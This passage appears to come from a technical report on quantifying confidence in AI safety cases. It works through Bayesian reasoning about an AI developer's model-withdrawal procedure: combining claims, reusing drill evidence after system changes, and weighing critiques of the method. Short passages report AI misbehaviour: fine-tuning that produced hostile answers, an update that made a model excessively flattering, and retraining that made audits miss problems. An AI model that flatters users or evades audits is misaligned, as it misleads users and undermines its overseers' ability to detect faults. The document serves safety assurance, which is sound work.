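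The calculation starts from the probability of each claim given its evidence. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues use 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims. They suggest getting such figures from a Delphi panel, a structured way of polling experts, but with language models instead of experts. If the panellists are all copies of one model, their agreement is weaker evidence because their judgements are not independent, as with the results of six drills with one crew.

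They then reduce each figure for doubts about its side-claim, which states the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. This leaves 48%, 81% and 56%. To combine them, they try two rules:

- The product rule multiplies the confidences, which gives about 0.2. It assumes that the claims are independent.
- The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) and subtracts the total from 100%. The total here is 115%, so the result is zero.

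The sum of doubts does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both rules. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each is false, however the claims are related. The rule therefore gives a safe lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true, though this limit is often too low to be useful.

They recognise that independence is doubtful in their own example, since the same team and budget may serve all three steps. They also note that both rules penalise thoroughness, because each uncertain claim an author adds lowers the result.

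Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the two rules, no longer recommend either for general use. They rework this example in their 2025 report on quantifying confidence and observe that each later claim is already worded as conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying is exact even without independence. That is correct only if the assessor gave the 81% and 56% assuming the earlier steps had worked.

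Their new method chooses a rule according to how the claims relate. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the rules give:

| Relation between the claims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Subtract the summed doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the last | Multiply conditional confidences (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
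| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risks | Take the average | 85% |
| All support the parent in the same way | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the parent independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Picking the wrong row can distort the result far more than misjudging an input by a few points. The row for identical support generalizes the example of two inspections that use the same checklist, where the second inspection adds no evidence.

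Multiplying doubts has another weakness, even when the sources are independent. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident in a claim, and either of two findings alone would raise that to 95%. Bayes' theorem gives 97.6% confidence after both findings. Multiplying the two 5% doubts gives 99.75%, because each 95% already includes the assessor's original belief, which is then counted twice. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) first discounts each source according to how well it supports the claim, but it also combines the sources as though they were independent.

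### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

Barrett and colleagues name Bayesian networks as an alternative when claims depend on one another. In such a network, the assessor gives a shared team its own node instead of adjusting the final figure for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response team has an 80% chance of being fully staffed. Each of the three steps (detection, revision and removal) works 90% of the time with a full team and 40% of the time with a depleted one, so each works 80% of the time overall. The product rule puts the chance that all three work at 0.8³, or 51%. The network calculates the two staffing cases separately and gives 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.4³, or 60%, which is higher because the steps tend to succeed together.

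A shared cause makes backups more likely to fail together, as it did for the duty manager and deputy who relied on one paging service. If any one of three such measures were enough, the chance that all three fail would be 0.8% assuming independence, but 4.4% according to the network.

In the network, evidence against one claim can also lower the probability of another. If detection fails in an exercise, the team is probably depleted, so the chance that removal would work falls from 80% to 60%. The product rule would leave it at 80%.

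Examining a shared cause can make the other evidence more valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby build a network for software tests whose oracle depends on the specification, using numbers they admit are made up. A correct program passes the tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 3. If engineers first establish that the specification is easy to test against, the figures become 99.5% and 13%, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

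Software cannot derive such a network from a written safety case, because the safety case rarely records which claims share a team, a list or a specification. Someone has to identify the shared causes and estimate their effects. Littlewood and Wright solved their own small network algebraically, and some of its results surprised them. They warn against trusting a purely numerical answer. The withdrawal developer can at least vary the inputs it is unsure of, such as the 5% chance of an incomplete list. If that chance were 2%, the developer's confidence would rise from 88% to 91%, enough to meet the target.

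## Carrying evidence across a change to the system

The developer is 93% confident that version 7 of its withdrawal procedure fails on at most one order in ten, based on its fault tree, a clean credential inspection and six passed drills. Suppose it now replaces its serving system, the software that runs the AI model and answers users' requests, and engineers rewrite the shutdown script to match. The result is version 8 of the procedure, which nobody has drilled. The six old drills are still evidence about paging, staffing and authority, none of which has changed, but counting them in full would assume that the new script works as well as the old one.

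Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that existing guidelines let assessors use evidence from before a change to the system but don't specify how much weight to give it.

### What each change affects

A change seldom affects all the evidence equally:

| What changes | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI model weights | Red-team results, tests for dangerous abilities, tests of filters that read the model's output | Withdrawal drills, if the model still runs on the same system |
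| Serving software | Script tests, step timings, drills of the whole procedure | Records of who answers pages, and how fast |
| Safeguards | Tests of the changed safeguard and of any that work alongside it | Tests of safeguards that work separately |
| Staff | Roster inspections, drills, the chance that somebody answers | Script tests |
| Users | The assumed mix of requests, loads and hours | Inspections of the design |
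| Attackers | Red-team results of every kind | Drills that involve no attacker |

The developer has no control over what the last two rows describe. A company that had tested its defences only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to discard the result when the far more capable attacker GPT-6 Astra appeared, even though the company's own network had not changed.

In a large safety case, reviewers can easily overlook evidence that a change has undermined. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, 2022) proposes software that searches the tree of claims and evidence and highlights whatever has become invalid. Its example is an emergency brake on a factory vehicle. Such a search needs records of what each test covered. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a driving log that labels every decision with the software version and the conditions, including the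 speed to within a narrow range. A drill record could similarly list the versions of the script, serving system and roster.

Drug regulators also have to decide when old data still apply. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), says to consider whether the earlier study had similar patients, treatments and measurements, how recent it is, and whether standard care has changed since. Companies should settle their method in advance, and the guidance suggests it can help to do this before seeing the old results they plan to borrow. The withdrawal developer already knows that its six drills passed, so an outsider who doesn't know the results could judge how relevant the drills are.

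Sometimes the developer can confine the change to one branch of the fault tree. After the clean inspection, the tree gives a 2% chance that the order reaches nobody with authority and a 0.9% chance of bad credentials. If both figures still hold, X stays within 10% as long as the new script misses servers on no more than 7.3% of orders. Starting from a uniform prior, the developer would be 90% confident that the script meets that limit after 30 clean tests, which engineers could run on a copy of the system in a day or two. But these tests don't measure whether a tired engineer will find the right button on the new control panel.

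Zhao and colleagues consider a similar argument for self-driving cars. A simple, unchanged safety subsystem might keep the car's overall reliability roughly constant while its learned software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may handle less well. Similarly, an unchanged output filter can perform worse after training changes how the AI model behind it phrases its answers.

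### Four ways to use the old drills

If the developer can't confine the change to one branch, it has to decide how far the old drills count as drills of version 8. Here are four options, all using the fault-tree prior, Beta(0.5, 9.5):

| Method | Prior for version 8 | Confidence before any new drill | After two new passes | If the first new drill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
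| Half weight | Beta(0.5, 12.5) | 89% | 92% | 56% |
| Full pooling | Beta(0.5, 15.5) | 93% | 94% | 65% |
| 80:20 mixture | 0.8 × Beta(0.5, 15.5) + 0.2 × Beta(1, 1) | 76% | 89% | 14% |

**Restarting** means that the developer goes back to its original prior, Beta(a, b), and ignores the old record. Its starting confidence of 84% still comes entirely from a fault tree that engineers drew for the old serving system, so they need to check that the tree also describes the new one. If it doesn't, and the developer falls back on a uniform prior, its confidence starts at 10%.

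**Pooling** means treating old and new drills as one series. With x failures in n old drills, the prior for the new version is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), which is the old posterior. This is correct only if the change left X unchanged.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that pooling is optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse, and an invented case shows why. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the old procedure fails on 1% of orders and a 30% chance that it fails on 50%. The change leaves a good procedure as it was and reduces a bad one's failure rate from 50% to 11%. After two new passes, someone who reuses the old distribution is 90% confident that X is at most 0.1, but the correct figure is 74%. The improved bad procedure still fails too often for the claim to be true, yet it is much more likely to pass drills than before.

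**Discounting.** A power prior raises the probability of the old record to a power w between 0 and 1 before using it:

prior for the new version ∝ original prior × (probability of the old record)^w

*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the result for passes and failures as Beta(a + wx, b + w(n − x)). Each old drill then counts as a fraction w of a new one, so at half weight the six old passes count as three.

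The main difficulty is choosing w, which *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* identifies as the main criticism of the method. Without any new drills, the developer in this example meets its 90% target if w is at least about 0.6 but misses it if w is 0.5. Few people could justify choosing one of those values over the other. Analysts can instead give w its own prior and update it with the new data, but one or two drills provide very little information about w.

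The developer could also give drills less weight as they age, to allow for small unrecorded changes. If a drill's weight halves each year, a series of quarterly drills never counts as more than 6.3 fresh ones, however long it runs. Starting from a uniform prior, a developer with a perfect record would then never get past 54% confidence.

**Mixing.** A discount applies the same weight whatever the new drills show. A mixture prior instead allows for two possibilities, that the old record still applies or that it is irrelevant:

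prior for the new version = w × old posterior + (1 − w) × vague prior

Here w is the probability that the old record applies. The first drills of the new version change w as well as X. Two passes raise w from 80% to 92%, because they had a 94% chance under the old posterior and only 33% under the uniform prior. A failure on the first drill instead lowers w from 80% to 20%, because it had a 3% chance under the old posterior and 50% under the uniform prior. This is why one failed drill lowers the developer's confidence to 14% under the mixture but only to 65% under pooling. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* calls this dynamic borrowing, because the new data affect how much of the old data the analysis uses.

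The weight should reflect a real belief about the change. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* defines the weight on the vague prior as the probability that old and new data conflict. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* says that in practice analysts often choose weights that keep the trial's error rates acceptable. The rare-disease paper's example uses an even split, which would start the withdrawal developer at 51% and bring it to 77% after two passes.

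The choice of vague prior can matter even more than the weight. If the developer mixed in the fault-tree prior instead of the uniform one, still at 80:20, its estimate would start at 91% and fall only to 59% after a failure. The uniform prior is right if the new serving system might have made the tree irrelevant, while the tree prior is right if engineers have redrawn the tree for the new system and only the old drills are in doubt.

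### Hierarchical models

A developer with several past versions can learn something about how good its versions usually are. A hierarchical model treats each version's failure probability as a separate draw from a common distribution whose shape is also uncertain:

X for each version ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), with priors for μ and k

Here μ is the average failure probability across versions, and k measures how alike they are. If k is very large, all versions are nearly the same and the model amounts to pooling.

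Suppose k is 10, and the developer thinks its versions are equally likely to average 5% or 20% failures. Before any drills, it is 53% confident that a given version meets the claim. If version 7 passes six drills, the developer's confidence rises to 78% for version 7 but only to 65% for version 8. Those passes are evidence about version 8 only because they make it more likely that the developer generally produces good versions. If three earlier versions had each passed six drills, its confidence in version 8 would be 79%. Passes by earlier versions could never raise it above 84%, because even a developer that averages 5% failures sometimes produces a bad version.

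Littlewood and colleagues object that the method requires a prior for every possible value of quantities like μ and k, when assessors already struggle to state a prior for one system. The versions must also be exchangeable. In the FDA's test for this, seeing all the results without their labels should not help someone guess which label belongs to which result. Versions that improve steadily fail this test, since the worst result probably belongs to the oldest version.

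When versions improve steadily, engineers sometimes fit a trend. Zhao and colleagues applied reliability growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as software matures, to 51 months of Waymo's data on how often human drivers took over from its cars. They checked each model's past forecasts against what happened and corrected for its errors, rather than trusting any single model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that reliability does not necessarily improve with every version, and concludes that a trend alone is not enough and each version needs some road testing.

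### After a failed drill and a repair

Restarting can be the least cautious option when the old record contains a failure. Suppose version 7 passes six drills and fails the seventh, and engineers then repair the fault. If the developer restarts from the fault tree, its confidence goes back up to 84%. If it keeps all seven results and assumes that the repair changed nothing, its confidence is 65%. If it gives each result half weight, its confidence is 73%, because the discount reduces the weight of the failure as well as the passes.

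Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper on conservative assessment cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that supports keeping the failure in the record after the fault is fixed. Keeping the old record and giving the repair no credit is more cautious than starting the count again, though many people consider restarting cautious. If the withdrawal developer keeps the old record, it needs 14 further clean drills to reach 90% confidence, rather than 4.

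Fourteen is probably too many if the fault was an expired credential and staff now check credentials every morning. But the failure is also evidence about the people and methods that let the fault through, and it remains so after the repair. The developer could report both figures, and use a figure between them only if it can explain why the repair justifies it.

### Confidence in improvement

The methods so far concern how similar the two versions are. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) instead ask how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse than the old one. They call this "confidence in improvement", although it also covers a change that makes no difference.

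They describe several kinds of evidence for it. Engineers may have built a replacement to the same specification with better methods, removed known defects, or added an independent safety monitor. The conditions may also have changed instead of the system, for instance when a product moves to a setting that strains it less.

The method can also carry evidence from exercises to real demands, if the exercises are harder. If half the drills take place out of hours but only a quarter of real orders arrive then, X is 16% in drills and 9% in reality, using the failure rates from the earlier office-hours example. The drills are then a stricter test than real use, provided that an out-of-hours drill is as hard as an out-of-hours order.

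The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference and rests on these assumptions:

- Demands on each version are independent, and each version has a constant failure probability.
- Neither version has failed.
- The assessor has the same prior confidence t that each version meets a strict engineering goal g.
- The assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse.

For the withdrawal procedure, let g be 0.01, t be 70% and c be 90%. These beliefs leave many possible priors for the pair of failure probabilities. When c is greater than t and t is above one half, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on four combinations:

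| Old version's X | New version's X | Weight | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | c + t − 1 | 60% |
| Just above 0.1 | Just above 0.1 | c − t | 20% |
| 0 | Just above 0.1 | 1 − c | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 − t − (c − t) | 10% |

After m old passes and n new ones, with m at least 1, the confidence that the new version's X is at most 0.1 is no lower than

0.6 × 0.99^(m+n) / [0.6 × 0.99^(m+n) + 0.2 × 0.9^(m+n) + 0.1 × 0.9^n]

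The bottom row of the table is missing from the formula because a procedure that always fails cannot pass even one drill.

With two new passes, the results are:

| Drills of the old version | Confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| None, or ignored | 74% |
| 1 pass | 72% |
| 6 passes | 77% |
| 20 passes | 83% |
| 100 passes | 73% |
| 300 passes | 26% |

The first few passes by the old version help less than one would expect, and one pass alone lowers confidence in the new version, because it rules out the combination in which the old version always fails and the new one is good. That combination had contributed 10 points to the starting confidence. Further passes make up the loss by making it less likely that both versions are slightly too unreliable.

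Confidence peaks at 28 old passes and then declines. By that point, the main remaining alternative is that the old version never fails and the new one's failure rate is just above the limit. Further old passes don't count against this combination, because a version that never fails passes every drill. They do count slightly against the combination in which both versions fail on 1% of orders, since such an old version has only a 37% chance of passing 100 drills in a row. After 100 old passes, the probability that the old version is perfect and the new one inadequate is 27%, up from 11% after six.

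The same holds for the cars studied by Salako and colleagues. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that each version meets the engineering goal and 95% confidence in improvement, 460 million miles without a death in the old version gives the most support to the new one. By their formula, the assessor would then be 94% confident in the new version before it had driven at all, and would be less confident if the old version's safe record were longer.

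Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior under which an excellent old system implies an inadequate new one. Experience doesn't usually support such a belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They suggest treating an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor may have left out something they know or made a mistake in turning evidence into probabilities. They also warn against choosing a statement of belief because it gives the best result.

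The 90% should come from a record of similar changes. If nine of the developer's last ten infrastructure changes left withdrawal no slower and no less reliable, the beta-binomial rule with a uniform prior gives 83% confidence that the next one will too. With 83% instead of 90%, six old passes and two new ones support only 72% confidence in the claim, which is less than the two new passes support alone.

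### When the new version is no worse however good the old one was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that a slightly different belief, which they call unconditional improvement, removes the problem. Under this belief, the assessor has the same confidence c that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old version's, whatever the old version's is. An excellent record for the old version then always counts in favour of the new one.

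This belief is reasonable for a change that only adds protection. Suppose the developer keeps its shutdown script and adds a separate switch that cuts off all network access to the AI model. If either can complete the withdrawal alone, the new procedure fails only on orders where the old one would also have failed. This analysis could still be wrong, for example if the switch also cuts off the script's own connection.

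As the old record grows without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the new version approaches

c × 0.99^n / [c × 0.99^n + (1 − c) × 0.9^n]

With c at 90% and two new passes, the figure is 92%, compared with 74% from the new version alone. The advantage shrinks as new drills accumulate, and after 15 the figures are 97% and 91%. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) likewise find that old evidence helps most while experience with the new version is limited.

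Before any new drill, the formula gives exactly c. In theory, a developer with a long enough record could meet its 90% target without drilling the new version. That would be unwise, because the final figure would be only the developer's own estimate of how often such analyses are right.

The new serving system doesn't qualify. Its script replaces the old one, so it can fail on orders that the old script would have handled. Version 7's performance, however good, doesn't guarantee that the new script will work, because engineers have since deleted the old code.

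### "Proven in use" rules

Regulators and standards bodies call arguments from past service "proven in use". IEC 61508 requires an identical system in identical conditions for such arguments, so the six old drills would not count as evidence.

Other rules are looser. Littlewood and colleagues mention French railway law, which requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one, and the FDA's simplified approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These rules allow comparison with an earlier system, but people had been using these ideas without a formal account of what they imply for reliability.

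How much the developer loses by following the strict rule depends on the change. Using the conservative figures for the new serving system, six old passes are worth less than two extra drills of version 8, and 20 are worth five or six. With 100 old passes, the developer would do slightly better under IEC 61508. The rule is much too harsh for the added network switch, where a long record could raise confidence by 18 points. Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say that this is rare and that the old evidence is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

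Applied literally to AI systems, the identical-system rule would also prevent the developer in the misuse safety case, with its daily updates, from ever using evidence more than a day old.

### Is a retrained AI model no worse?

Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour anywhere, including in areas the new training data didn't cover, whereas engineers who edit a script can often see which parts they have changed. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

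Ordinary product updates can also go wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after release because it had made the model excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's offline tests and trials with users had looked good, but its release checks included no specific test for flattery. Passing the existing tests therefore showed only that the update was no worse in the ways those tests measured.

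Retraining can also make a test less sensitive, as adversarial training did in the *AuditBench* experiments. If an audit finds fewer problems in a retrained model, the model may have fewer problems, or the audit may now miss more of them. The positive controls used to estimate the audit's detection probability therefore need the same retraining.

Developers do not always claim that a new AI model is no riskier than its predecessor. Anthropic raised its risk rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which would be hard to reconcile with high confidence in improvement.

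For a narrow claim, though, the developer can measure confidence in improvement directly by giving both versions the same prompts. Suppose that, of 2,000 harmful prompts, 12 get a harmful answer from only the old version and 4 from only the new one. Prompts on which both versions behave the same way don't show which is better. Starting from a uniform prior on the share of differences that favour the new version, the beta-binomial rule gives Beta(13, 5), and so a 98% probability that the new version is no worse on prompts like these. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so 12 variants of one jailbreak would be much weaker evidence.

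A developer that can run 2,000 prompts on the new version may not need the old evidence, since it can test afresh. Carrying evidence forward is more useful for slow and costly exercises such as withdrawal drills and expert red-team campaigns. But such prompts can't show that a retrained model is no worse against experts who adapt their attacks, so the developer can't use the 98% as c when it carries over evidence from an expert campaign.

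The claim that the changed system is "no worse" is most credible when the developer keeps the AI model fixed and adds an independent filter that can only block answers. Even then, the claim covers only missed harmful requests, because the new filter will probably block more harmless requests.

### When to hold a fresh exercise

Pooling gives the developer 93% confidence. Under the mixture prior, that confidence falls by about 0.8 points for each percentage point of probability that the change has made the old record irrelevant. Once that probability exceeds about 3%, confidence falls below 90%, and the developer needs a new drill before it can repeat its claim. If the probability is 20%, it needs three clean drills.

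Three per cent is a low threshold, and most changes to how the AI model is served will exceed it. For automated vehicles, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Change Control* includes a flow chart and an approval matrix for changes. The withdrawal developer could write a similar matrix in advance:

| Change | What to do before relying on the old figure |
|---|---|
| New serving system, cloud partner or login system | Surprise drill of the whole procedure |
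| Smaller night shift, or new rules on who may order a withdrawal | Surprise drill at night |
| AI agent takes over a step from a person | Surprise drill, with a log the agent cannot alter |
| Small edit to the shutdown script | Repeated script tests on a copy |
| New engineer on the roster | Credential check and a test page |
| Retrained AI model on the same serving system | New red-team campaign; no withdrawal drill |
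| New public jailbreak, or a more capable AI model available to attackers | New red-team campaign |

RobotCorp's rule is stricter. After any change, its coding agent may not merge code until the company has revalidated it. That is reasonable when validation is quick and a pause does little harm. But a developer can't suspend its ability to withdraw a dangerous AI model while it waits for a drill, so it should keep the old serving system available until the new one has passed, or limit access to the AI model in the meantime.

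The risk from small changes also accumulates. If each of ten edits has a 98% chance of doing no harm, and the edits are independent, the chance that none of them does harm is 82%. With 90 daily updates between quarterly tests, each update would need a 99.9% chance of doing no harm to keep the chance that none does harm at 91%. The developer should therefore also limit the number of minor changes, or the time, between full exercises.

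Some results should trigger a new exercise even when nobody has recorded a change. If shutdown times suddenly double, or a drill fails soon after a long run of passes, something may have changed without anyone noticing. FDA uses the term "prior-data conflict" for a result that was very unlikely under the prior, and advises companies to simulate such conflicts before a trial begins. The withdrawal developer can do the same on a small scale by deciding, before version 8's first drill, what it will do if that drill fails.

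## Checking the result and deciding what it permits

Version 8 of the withdrawal procedure has passed its first three surprise drills. Under the 80:20 mixture prior, the developer's confidence that X is at most 0.1 has risen from 76% to 91%, one percentage point above its target. Because the margin is so small, a modest error in the calculation could reverse the conclusion. The developer can look for such errors with four checks, starting with the quickest.

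### List the assumptions

The developer should write down everything the 91% takes for granted, the evidence for it, and how far confidence would fall if it were wrong:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not know about the new drills | An outsider drew the times at random | 84%, if they had a week's notice |
| The three drills are independent | A different crew ran each one | 88%, with a correlation of 0.3 |
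| The old record has an 80% chance of applying | Paging and staffing have not changed | 86%, if the chance is 60% |
| The list of places where the AI model runs is complete | None | 87%, if there is a 5% chance of an omission |

The calculation fails this check if an assumption has no supporting evidence and a plausible error in it would lower confidence below the target. The bottom row fails, so the developer cannot yet rely on the 91%.

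Some assumptions are certainly false, such as the assumption that two drills at one company are fully independent. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues call such useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods" and require safety-case writers to show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. They consider searching for these falsehoods to be among the most valuable additions to current safety-case practice.

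They also ask the decision-maker to sign a statement of what they do not understand and whether it matters. Tests of the decision-maker's ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise would support the statement. For example, an executive at the withdrawal developer might have to predict what the 91% would become after one failed drill. The correct answer is 51%, and someone who guesses 85% is not ready to rely on the figure. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

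### Vary the prior and the weight on old drills

The developer specified alternative priors before the drills and can now calculate the result under each. The table does not account for the doubt about the list.

| Treatment of earlier evidence | Confidence after three clean drills of version 8 |
|---|---|
| Old drills counted in full | 95% |
| 90% chance that the old record applies | 93% |
| 80% chance (the reported figure) | 91% |
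| 60% chance | 86% |
| 50% chance | 82% |
| Old drills ignored, fault-tree prior kept | 89% |
| Old drills ignored, 70% belief that X ≤ 0.01 | 76% |
| Old drills ignored, uniform prior | 34% |

The most useful number to draw from such a table is the tipping point, the weight at which the decision changes. Here it is 75%, because confidence falls below 90% if the old record has a smaller chance of applying. The calculation fails this check if a competent reviewer could defend a value on the other side of it. Few reviewers would insist on 80% but rule out 70%, so the result is fragile, and the report has to state this clearly.

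Each additional clean drill of version 8 lowers the tipping point. After five, a 58% chance would be enough, and after six, a 50% chance would be enough.

FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials recommends a related measure, the effective sample size, which expresses a prior as an equivalent number of patients. If the old record applies, the developer's prior has the weight of 16 demands, ten from the fault tree and six from the old drills. The three new drills then supply only 3/19 of the information. This imbalance is not an error, but because of it a reviewer should spend most of the available time on the fault tree and the old record.

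### Compare predictions with results

Before the drills, the mixture prior gave a 78% chance that all three would pass. They did, which is reassuring, but it would also have happened about half the time if X were 0.2. Step times are a stronger test, as they were for the earlier fault-tree model. Suppose the simulation gave an 80% range for each of four steps in each of the three drills. About ten of the twelve measured times should fall inside their ranges. If only five did, that would be strong evidence against the simulation, because one with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 250 attempts, assuming independent errors.

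A prior-data conflict, meaning a result that the prior made very unlikely, is the sign of failure, but a mixture prior can hide one. At least two late withdrawals in three drills would have a probability of 0.8% if the old record applied, but 11% under the whole mixture, because almost any result is plausible under its vague part. The developer should therefore test the informative part separately.

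Updating alone cannot reveal such a failure, because Bayes' theorem produces a posterior even if none of the hypotheses in the calculation is close to the truth.

### Keep a record of past predictions

The developer cannot directly score the claim that X is at most 0.1, because nobody observes X, but it can score forecasts of things it will observe, such as whether the next drill passes, an inspection finds a bad credential, or a software change slows the script. Collecting forty such forecasts might take a year or two.

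If the developer gave each of 40 predictions a 90% chance, about 36 should come true. A total of 35 would be unremarkable. A well-calibrated forecaster would get 29 or fewer less than once in 500 times, so a total of 29 would suggest that the team's 90% predictions come true closer to 73% of the time. A result that low fails this check and undermines every prior the team has set by judgement.

The record has to include inaccurate forecasts and calculations the developer later withdrew. Even then, success with easy forecasts does not prove skill with hard ones. A team may predict script times very well and still be unable to predict how staff would react to a real order on a holiday.

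### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Some critics doubt that anyone should calculate confidence in a safety argument at all. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which track uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's own example where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the output became absurd.

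They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three came without a worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example unsuitable for the purpose. Their counterexamples include these:

- In an argument covering 21 hazards, they replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it remained. The calculated support for the claim that engineers had dealt with every hazard fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable.
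- They then merged 19 of those hazards into one, with the same system and the same evidence. The argument became unacceptable.
- In another technique, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.
- A third technique relies on a questionnaire that asks whether information exists about the competence of staff. Records proving that the staff are incompetent would earn a "yes".

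They also found little evidence that any technique worked in practice. One team tested its method on 31 Master's students, and another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Few of the papers stated a decision rule, so a reader could not tell whether 80% confidence was enough. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust a precise figure more than an equally unproven judgement in words.

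The same tests apply to the withdrawal calculation. If the shutdown script missed servers on half of all orders, the fault tree's total would rise to 51%, because the probability at an OR gate is at least as high as that of its most likely input. Splitting the script fault into two smaller faults with the same combined probability leaves the total unchanged. If the list of locations were almost certainly incomplete, confidence in the claim would fall almost to zero.

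The calculation does better here than the nine techniques mainly because it concerns a countable event, a late withdrawal. But passing these tests does not make it accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest three further tests: whether different analysts reach similar figures from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system lead to similar figures, and whether higher confidence goes with fewer accidents. The developer can try the first in a week by giving the same file to two analysts who do not confer. It will never have enough real orders for the third, so it has to use the forecast record instead.

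### Replies, and the use of ranges and words

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the absurd results come from applying numbers to arguments that are already unsound. In their method, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, then try to defeat it, and calculate confidence only if it survives. Strong evidence that a hazard is not controlled would stop the process before any calculation. They call the merging of hazards contrived, since confidence in the pieces should change when someone divides a claim differently.

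This deals well with blatant faults, but less convincingly with a claim that assessors accept with some hesitation. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 50%, Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule gives 93% for the whole, and a reader who sees only the total will miss the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to find weakly supported claims, which means publishing the figure for each part as well as the total.

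They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Different readings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Reporting both a numerical estimate and any expert objections would have guarded against either mistake.

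For the withdrawal procedure, the developer could report 91% confidence, with a range of 82% to 95% depending on how relevant the old drills are, and add that the night-shift manager doubts whether staff would act without phoning a director. The range spans the 90% target, so the person taking the decision has to say which treatment of the old drills they accept, and why. Reporting the range is still better than reporting only a single figure, which would hide that choice.

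### The 2026 critique of frontier AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues are concerned more with when safety work happens than with numbers. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to justify a finished system by citing tests that found nothing wrong with it. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

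They also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable and uncertain as frontier AI, and they think formal proof is unlikely to work for large general-purpose neural networks. This objection is strong for claims about what an AI model might do, but weaker for claims about a withdrawal procedure, which follows the same few steps each time.

Their point about timing does apply. A developer that first calculates its confidence when the procedure is finished can only accept the figure or dispute it. If it had run the calculation during design, it could have seen that relying on a single paging service doubled the probability that an order reaches nobody with authority, and bought a second service.

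A developer may also need to keep reducing risk after meeting a target. UK safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a second on-call engineer costs little, the developer should hire one even at 91%. Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log that assigns each unresolved hazard to someone, and a named owner who accepts the remaining risk. The report has to add both because a posterior distribution doesn't include them.

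### How much further operation a clean record supports

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives a method for working out how long a company can go on relying on a measure that has never failed. The method formalises the common practice of starting on a small scale and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong.

Let p be the prior probability that the system is fault-free. Suppose it has completed some amount of operation without a failure, and the manager wants it to complete k times as much again. If the system does have faults, call the chance that it would have survived the past operation s. Its chance of surviving past and future operation together is then s^(1+k), and Bayes' theorem gives

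confidence in no future failure = [p + (1 − p) × s^(1+k)] / [p + (1 − p) × s]

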